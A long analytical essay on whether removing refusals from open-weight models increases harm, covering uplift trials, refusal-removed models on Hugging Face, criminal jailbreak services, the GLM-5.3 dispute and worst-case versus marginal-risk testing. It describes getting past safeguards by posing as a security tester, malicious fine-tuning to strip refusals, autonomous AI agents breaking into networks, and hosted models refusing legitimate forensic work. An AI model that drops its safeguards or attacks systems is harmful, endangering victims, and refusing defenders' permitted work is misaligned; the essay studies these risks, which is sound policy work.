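A non-significant result shouldn't decide the matter by itself. Standard significance tests strictly limit false alarms, but as OpenAI points out, missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. A developer might therefore ask which effect sizes a trial has ruled out, instead of whether it has proved an effect exists. By that standard, the laboratory trial is evidence against a large increase in novices' abilities from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase.

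### Friction that remains in chat models

On some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, novices using chat models did much worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% on their own, while novices using them scored 25%, about half as much. On another test, LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. If the models were effortless to use, the novices would have done at least as well as the models alone.

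They seem to have lost some of it by trusting the models too little. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring would have been a poor strategy in the laboratory, where the models were often wrong, and a novice can't easily tell the two situations apart.

Sometimes, though, people help. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard short questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some of the novices had found questions from this test online, which may account for part of the difference. Yu and colleagues also let their model attack the network with nobody directing it. It scored 76, more than the average for the 20 people who used it, but 13 of those people got into the internal network and the model alone never did. The users stepped in 1,131 times in total, most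 often to tell the model what to try next.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible, but trials have not confirmed it yet. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts used a more compliant model. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

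So instruction tuning removes the difficulty of getting a model to answer, but users still have to know what to ask and whether to believe the reply. These trials all used chat models, so they can't show how hard it was to get an answer from a raw model. Most compare people who have a chat model with people who have no model.

Reflection came closer by comparing two models. Before releasing its own model, Beam, the company had a small number of novices spend five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3 and no other source. The participants didn't know which model they had. Experts' criteria for a workable plan covered 14 areas. Participants averaged 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam.

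The scores don't show why the gap is so large. Kimi K3 may know more, refuse less or explain itself better. Reflection also had an interest in showing that its model would add little to what people could already get. On friction, the trial mainly shows that comparing models directly is practical and can produce very large differences.

### The missing trial

None of the trials above included a raw model. To test the effect of difficulty of use directly, researchers could give some people a raw model and others a version of the same model tuned to follow requests. The task could be harmless, such as repairing a broken web server, so that refusals would hardly matter and nobody would learn anything dangerous. Participants would be adults with no relevant training, randomly assigned to four groups.

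| Group | What participants have | What the group adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | The internet only | The level that people reach without a model |
| Raw | The internet and a raw model behind a plain text box | What a raw model is worth to someone who doesn't know how to prompt it |
| Prompted | The same, with a ready-made prompt of worked examples | How much of the difficulty a copied text removes |
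| Tuned | The internet and the same model after brief instruction tuning | How much of the difficulty remains once the model answers plain requests |

The trial would need a base model that has seen little instruction data. Many recent "base models" have seen a lot, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The tuned version should get only brief tuning on example answers, roughly as Alpaca did, because a long course of reinforcement learning might make the model more capable as well as easier to use, and the trial couldn't separate the two effects.

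The main outcome could be whether the server works at the end, which a program can check. A second task whose success isn't obvious would also be useful, such as planning a safe laboratory procedure, with experts grading the plans. A raw model should be at a greater disadvantage on the second task, because participants can't try its suggestions until one works.

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. If a share p₁ succeeds with the raw model and a share p₂ with the tuned one, the usual approximation for each group is

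n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The success rates below are invented.

| Success with the raw model | Success with the tuned model | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 316 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 | 1,164 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 1,728 |

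Success doubles in both the top and bottom rows, but the bottom row needs more than five times as many people because success is so rare. Hong and colleagues had this problem. A fair number of people should therefore be able to finish the task, and the graders should record partial progress. Testing three differences between groups instead of one, with a suitably stricter standard for each, would require about a third more people.

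A trial with 316 people is feasible. Three four-hour sessions each would total about 3,800 hours, a sixth of the time participants spent in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. Holding several sessions would also show whether the difficulty lasts. If the raw group catches up by the third day, then difficulty of use delays people but does little to stop them.

Several possible results would matter for policy. If the raw group did no better than the internet group while the tuned group did much better, difficulty of use would be a real barrier. If the prompted group also matched the tuned group, a single shared prompt would be enough to remove that barrier. If the raw and tuned groups did equally well, difficulty of use would never have been much of a safeguard against people who try.

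Even this trial would probably miss some of the effect of difficulty, which protects partly by making people give up. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A mildly curious person at home has no such incentive to continue after a raw model answers a question with nine more questions. To measure how often people give up, the researchers could let participants stop at any time without losing pay and record how many in each group quit.

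## Have ready-made unrestricted models led to more harm?

Researchers chose who received a model in the trials, but anyone can download a chat model with its refusals already removed, even without the skill to remove them. If refusals were holding back many would-be offenders, crime involving AI should have grown as these models spread.

### What people can download or rent

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. This count is only a loose measure of supply, because several uploads can be compressed copies of the same model. Many of the models are probably too small to be much use to a criminal. The count also doesn't show who downloads them. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards claims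 that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, but a toolmaker has an obvious interest in believing that.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another version by the same uploader, which users can download after accepting some conditions. The uploader says this one refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic reached with its own edit. Stokel-Walker also found models that other uploaders openly advertised for attacks, including one whose creators say they tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond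 to questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

An uploader can evade a rule about what a model is designed for by changing its description, since the same weights can be published under a frank name or a bland one. A rule about what a model can do would be harder to evade, but it might also ban the ordinary GLM-5.3, which usually went ahead with an attack in Anthropic's trials if told it was a security exercise.

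Large models still need expensive hardware. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 380 gigabytes, so someone with only a laptop has to use a much smaller model or pay for access to a large one. The notes to Lambert's (2026) podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* link to two companies that offer API access to models with their refusals removed. Customers don't need the hardware or any knowledge of how the removal works. Like any hosting company, these two could watch for crimes, but customers who want a model that never refuses may not want a provider that reports them.

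Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without safeguards to everyone is a different matter. Ready-made models should make the most difference to people who are willing to commit a crime but not to spend a weekend learning how to edit a model. There is little evidence on how many such people there are.

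### What criminals are known to have used

Criminals were selling AI services within a year of ChatGPT's release. *Malla*, a 2024 paper by Zilong Lin, Jian Cui and colleagues, studied 212 of these services. Some sellers ran uncensored open models, while others passed their customers' requests to an ordinary hosted model with a jailbreak attached. The team recovered 182 prompts written to get past hosted models' protections. Customers of the jailbreak services were misusing a hosted model, perhaps without knowing it, so the number of criminal AI services is a poor guide to how much crime depends on open models.

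Criminals' early interest was uneven. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a 2023 study of criminal forums by the security company Sophos, found considerable scepticism, including suspicions that some sellers were cheating their customers. But models at the time could do little more than write text and short programs.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives a reason why skilled criminals might not bother with AI. Saxe argues that a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation by traditional methods, so it gains less from AI than defenders, who are currently losing. Saxe adds that AI capable of deceiving people has been widely available for a few years without completely changing how attackers work. This argument is an expert's opinion rather than a survey of offenders, and it dates from 1 July, before GLM-5.3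 existed. It also leaves out the less skilled, who seemed to gain most in the trial of penetration testing.

The best-documented cases involve hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security company testing defences. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a revelation in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

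Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. The attackers in Anthropic's cases did use a closed model, but Anthropic could describe those cases because it had records of what the attackers typed. A developer has no such records when offenders run a downloaded model on their own machines, so misuse of hosted models will dominate the public evidence even if misuse of open models is more common.

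Investigators have found at least one attack that used an open model. In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described a spying program that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and ran the commands it got back to collect documents and system information from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The model was the ordinary chat version, run on a hosted service and still trained to refuse harmful requests. The attackers didn't need an unrestricted version, because a request for commands that list a computer's files looks harmless. Investigators could identify the model only because the captured program contained its name.

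Often there is no such clue. The security company Sysdig has described a ransomware operation in which an AI agent reportedly broke into a server, moved through the network, encrypted files and demanded a ransom, all without human instructions. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) retells the case without naming a model, so the case could be evidence about open models, hosted models or neither.

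### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On 29 September, about a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They added that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

Z.ai had said in August that it gave the model several layers of protection. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone with a downloaded copy can leave out the rest.

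Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, wrote on 6 October that there was little public evidence that much had changed, although GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert thought the leak would have caused more incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

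Anthropic and Lambert could both be right, because Anthropic's judgement concerns what attackers are now able to do and Lambert's concerns what they had visibly done by early October. GLM-5.3 may have greatly increased the share of people able to obtain a capable hacking tool while the number of successful attacks stayed low, either because of later obstacles or because criminals take time to adopt new tools. A month is a short time for adoption, since a group has to hear about the model, find hardware, try it, fail for a while and then choose a victim, who may not notice the break-in for months.

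Lambert's claim about April is weaker than the claim about October. Between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its model, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some flaws that a criminal could have found with a leaked model in April were presumably fixed by September. A quiet September is therefore partly evidence that the head start worked, and it can't show that it was unnecessary.

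Some warnings in April were nevertheless too strong, or at least too vague about timing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several of them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Wiblin's prediction looks doubtful so far, if GLM-5.3 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's has no deadline, so a month without serious harm can't refute it, and it is hard to say what evidence could.

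Lambert wrote that piece on 30 October because the month, which people were calling "Black October", had been less quiet than expected. Researchers had disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were strained, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert still largely stood by the earlier argument, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies work with software.

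The disclosures are difficult to use as evidence for either side. People usually disclose vulnerabilities so that they can be fixed, so a wave of disclosures is partly a sign of defenders at work, though attackers can also learn from them where to look. Lambert presents the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI in general, rather than of GLM-5.3 in particular, began to materialise. The best closed models were still ahead of GLM-5.3, by six to seven months on Barry's estimate, and many defenders had access to them. As for Binance, thieves were stealing from cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help.

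### An exploit is one step of several

The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues shows more exactly how GLM-5.3 could help a criminal. The model exploited the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Few attackers could do this before, because it took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took 12 hours and produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click.

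Lambert replies that finding an exploit is only one step. The attacker still has to put the page online and get people with the right version of Firefox to visit it. Making money from the attack then takes further steps, such as using a stolen login before its owner notices, moving the money and not getting caught.

How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. A newcomer would face all those later steps for the first time. But a gang that already sends fraudulent links to millions of people knows how to do them, and may have lacked only a way into a fully updated browser, which the exploit could provide.

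The technical steps have also become less of a barrier. In one attempt, Firefox's protections stopped the model after its first success, so it added further stages until the attack worked. GLM-5.3 also sometimes completed long chains of dependent stages in the simulated attacks that Pogorelec describes. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest for steps that involve victims, banks and the police, where a better hacking model helps least.

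Defenders can close much of the patch gap themselves. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker whose model needs only 12 hours can still have several days left. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

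### When refusals got in the defenders' way

In July 2026, refusals hampered the victim of an attack rather than the attacker. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The agent had acted thousands of times through temporary computers, leaving more than 17,000 records for the company to review.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading commercial models through APIs. To reconstruct the attack, they had to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. AI agents reportedly did in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging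 Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) also credits GLM-5.2, and the company has advised other defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

Hugging Face was the victim of one of the year's most widely discussed AI attacks and had thousands of records of it, but could not tell from them what kind of model was responsible. At first, it didn't know whether its attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. It was neither, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

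This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but weaker evidence for removing refusals, because the accounts refer to GLM-5.2 itself, not an edited version. The investigators needed a model on their own machines that would examine malicious code, and the released model apparently did. Companies that host models could also meet part of this need by giving verified investigators less restricted access, though that would not keep the stolen credentials in-house.

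Experts disagree about whether unrestricted models are worth having. Woodward accepts that they are effective tools for security professionals investigating vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, and points out that nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped show how to remove refusals by editing a model's weights, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for a compromise that lets users customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

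### Why silence is weak evidence

By 6 October there were no serious attacks that anyone had publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb that summarises Lambert's first post. How reassuring that is depends on how often such attacks would become known. Somebody has to notice the attack, work out that the attacker used AI, identify the model and publish the finding. If there were m attacks with the model, and each had an independent chance q of getting through all these stages, then

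chance of no public attribution = (1 − q)^m

Nobody knows q, so the table tries three values.

| Attacks that used the model | No attribution if q = 10% | No attribution if q = 1% | No attribution if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

If investigators could trace one attack in ten, silence would almost rule out 100 attacks. If they could trace only one in a hundred, silence would be fairly unsurprising even after 100 attacks, and would favour "no attacks" over "100 attacks" by less than three to one. Hugging Face's experience suggests that the share they can trace is low for open models, and it must be lower still for attacks that happened last week. But people would notice if hospitals or power grids across a country stopped working, even if it took months to find out which model the attackers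 had used. Silence is therefore decent evidence against the worst predictions for the first month, but poor evidence about ordinary theft and extortion.

Tracing a crime to a particular model would also not show whether the model led to more harm. If the police found GLM-5.3 on a burglar's laptop, they would still need to know whether the burglar could have committed the burglary with a hosted model or older tools. If the copy was unrestricted, removing the refusals may have made little difference, because it is so easy to persuade the original not to refuse. Strictly, the harm done by unrestricted models is only the harm that offenders would not have done with the models as released.

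Researchers could get better data by recording how soon criminals attack newly fixed flaws, and comparing flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit in tests with flaws that it can't. Suppose that after Z.ai published the model's weights, the share attacked within a week rose from 4% to 9% for flaws the model can exploit, but only from 4% to 6% for the others. The extra three percentage points would be only a rough estimate of the effect of models like GLM-5.3, because other models, including hosted ones that improved over the same months, can probably exploit the same flaws.

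Investigators need evidence from the attackers' side to tell whether they used an open model or a hosted one. Seized computers may contain the weights and a history of requests, which would also show whether the offender chose an unrestricted version and how much help they needed to use it. Companies that rent out unrestricted models hold similar records. Defenders can also set up decoy servers with hidden text that a person would ignore but an AI agent might obey, such as an instruction to state which model it is. However, models often get their own names wrong.

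Interviews and court records could reveal how many people tried an unrestricted model and gave up. These people don't appear in attack logs and leave no victims to report them, but they matter most for judging difficulty of use as a safeguard.

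## Which version of a released model should be tested for danger?

Investigators may need months to learn which model a criminal used, if they ever find out. To learn how dangerous an open model is, a developer or government therefore has to test it, preferably before the weights are public. It also has to choose which version to test, because an attacker could use the same release as a hard-to-use text predictor, a chat assistant or a specialized model with tools.

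### Five versions of one release

| Version | Whose abilities it represents | What a test of it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights as published | A newcomer who types plain questions into a raw model | Whatever a shared prompt or some cheap instruction tuning would add |
| Chat model | An ordinary user, or an attacker who gives up after a refusal | Everything the model knows but declines to say |
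| Chat model without refusals | Anyone who downloads a modified copy | Skills that more training or better tools would add |
| Model after worst-case fine-tuning | A well-funded team that knows machine learning | The effect of a good scaffold, and how few people could do the training |
| Fine-tuned model with a good scaffold and a stated budget | The strongest attacker who can spend that much | Methods that people invent after the test |

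Developers have mostly tested the chat model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open releases reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the model before an attacker has done anything to it.

Raw weights may score low on a danger test because the model knows little or because the tester used the wrong format, and the tester may be unable to tell which. A developer that plans to publish raw weights would learn more by tuning a copy to follow instructions, without any safety training, and testing that copy.

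### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could, a process Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist training data and can spend at least $1 million on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own products.

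The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while working on specialist questions and looking for errors planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a command line, a browser and 264 puzzles from security competitions, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

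The biology training raised scores substantially. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned model scored above the 20% that OpenAI estimated for human experts. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though some of the training data targeted that weakness.

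The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than a non-refusing version of OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was usually the best of the open models, though often narrowly. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, did slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on protocols and was statistically level with its rivals on the written questions. It was clearly ahead only on a new troubleshooting test, where the released model was also clearly ahead. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

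The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. In simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless the testers gave them hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model never tried to use it in 74% of attempts, and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general faults such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

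Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues examined how gpt-oss compared with existing models and whether it advanced the frontier in biology or hacking. They also examined how much capability stronger elicitation could add, and how easily someone could carry it out after the release. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing the frontier much. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, along with threat models and available safeguards.

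Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither needs a seven-figure budget. A much poorer attacker could presumably have achieved a good part of that gain, which makes their answer about elicitation less reassuring than it first seems.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of its choices made release harder to justify. It didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training sets small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Z.ai later more than doubled its model's score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, through post-training alone. That was a different model and probably a much bigger effort,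 so it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it suggests that the "worst case" OpenAI tested was the worst that one team could produce in the time it had.

### How governments tested the GLM models

The US and UK government institutes have mostly tested open models as released. To assess GLM-5.2, the US institute, CAISI, downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers. Its parent agency released the assessment on 17 July (NIST, 2026). CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that everything worked. Scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

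CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place. It tested American closed models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, though the models could still refuse. CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound, since users can remove an open model's refusals. GLM-5.2's refusals hardly affected its hacking scores. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten long tasks that involved building an exploit.

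*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests of GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

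Both institutes express the result as a lag, meaning the age of the closed model that an open one matches.

| Tester and measure | GLM-5.2 performed like | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
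| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

Open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's tests during most of 2025. UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before anyone can download something similar. But it didn't try to get the most out of GLM-5.2 and says it probably underestimated open models slightly. Neither institute tried fine-tuning GLM-5.2 for hacking, which might have shortened the lag further.

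In July, the institutes also tested a model before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, which is a drawback of testing before release.

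CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and estimated the lag at about four months. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the same model in October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. On 32 of the 41 tasks, it had never called the tool that scores an exploit. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose almost fourteenfold.

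| Tester | Set-up | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, at first | One attempt per task | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, after changing the settings | One attempt per task | 8.34 |
| Z.ai | Its own set-up | about 8.70 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts per task | about 9.8 |

Difficulty of use had misled the testers. They were experts working with a fully trained agent, yet without published results that contradicted their own, they might have concluded that GLM-5.3 was harmless. A raw model is harder to direct and few people test one, so the same mistake would be easier to make and harder to notice. As the Japanese institute warns, failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks it.

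Tests can also overstate ability. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out code it had memorised, even though Irregular had explicitly banned this, and reached correct answers that way. A test that counted only correct answers would have credited the model with finding flaws that it partly remembered.

### Worst case or marginal risk?

Some people argue that only the worst-case version matters, because nobody can recall published weights. A company that finds a dangerous use of its hosted model can block it the same day. UK AISI writes that after an open release, the options of monitoring users, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model "are lost permanently". Scaffolds and fine-tuning methods also keep improving, so even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what attackers will be able to do with the weights in two years.

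Others object that tests relying on a laboratory's own training skill overstate what real attackers can do. OpenAI used software, data and staff that hardly any criminal has. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Counting every ability brought out this way against a release would make almost any good model look unacceptable, including one that gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

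Critics of worst-case testing prefer to measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond existing tools and models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for doing this. An assessor starts with a specific threat, then asks how large it already is and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence of the risk the open model adds, judges how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps.

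Advocates of worst-case testing have a good answer to the point about skill, which is that only one person with a laboratory's abilities has to do the work and publish the result. It's less clear that anyone would, because someone who spends $1 million on a specialist hacking model has reasons to keep it private. Someone who removes refusals for a few dollars can give the result away, so sharing makes cheap modifications a bigger concern than expensive ones, at least until an expensive one leaks.

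One problem with marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open model adds 10% to the number of successful attacks, and assessors approve each one because 10% is small. After 12 releases, the number has more than tripled (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. Assessors could also compare each release with both the best current open model and the best one available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025.

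The two sides are partly answering different questions. Worst-case testing concerns which version to test, and marginal risk concerns what to compare it with, so a developer can do both, as OpenAI tried to. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the existing models as thoroughly as the new one. Considering marginal risk does not always favour release. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did far better on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, which had come out weeks earlier, so GLM-5.3 added a lot to the capabilities people could already download.

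Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing the weights was, as far as he knew, the first that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks of testing with security partners gives defenders a short head start, but it protects people for longer only if a bad result could have stopped the release.

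### Does withholding the raw weights help?

A developer might release a chat model but withhold the raw one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Attackers then don't get a model that never had safety training, but they can make something similar. Within two weeks of the release, the researcher Jack Morris had made the smaller gpt-oss model behave more like a raw model by training it a little further on ordinary web text. The result only imitates the raw model, whose weights remain secret. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, since anyone who wants a compliant assistant can remove the refusals from the chat model directly.

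Withholding the raw weights mostly affects researchers, who lose the chance to study what a model learned in pretraining or to compare the model before and after safety training. An imitation of the raw model is a poor substitute for these purposes.

Withholding the chat weights might do more, because most attackers couldn't have repeated the post-training that made GLM-5.3 so good at hacking. If Z.ai had published only the raw weights, anyone could have cheaply trained them to follow instructions, but they would have lacked the long training on realistic tasks. For hacking, the chat weights are therefore probably more dangerous to publish, even though they are the ones trained to refuse harmful requests. A raw-only release would help only until another developer did similar training and shared the result, and few customers would want a raw model.

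### What the rules count

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, already covers more than the model as released. In its chapter for developers of the most powerful models, signatories agree to test with elicitation at least as strong as relevant attackers could realistically achieve, and the code mentions fine-tuning and scaffolds among the techniques. They must also build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

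The word "realistically" doesn't settle the main dispute, which is over what resources to assume an attacker has. A developer could argue that realistic attackers have $200 and a rented graphics card, while a regulator might be thinking of a national government.

People who modify somebody else's model face a much higher threshold. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier generally takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger Olmo 3, that would be about 373,000 GPU-hours, whereas turning the base model into a chat model took about 7,000. Anthropic needed only about 2,200 to remove the refusals from the much larger GLM-5.3. The modifications that matter most for misuse are therefore far too small to trigger these duties, so only the original developer has a duty to consider them.

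California's SB 1047 would have made that responsibility explicit. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks of post-training modifications and take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" caused mass casualties or comparable harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If fine-tuning took more operations than that and cost more than $10 million, the new version would have been the fine-tuner's responsibility.

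An attack like the one OpenAI simulated, with a seven-figure budget, would have cost less than $10 million, so the bill would have held the original developer responsible. The bill also partly accounted for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report on new frontier models before deploying them. A developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold, but the law has no counterpart to SB 1047's clause on derivatives. At the federal level, CAISI's reports on the GLM models came out after the weights did, so they could warn defenders but not influence the releases.

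### Could text prediction set a limit?

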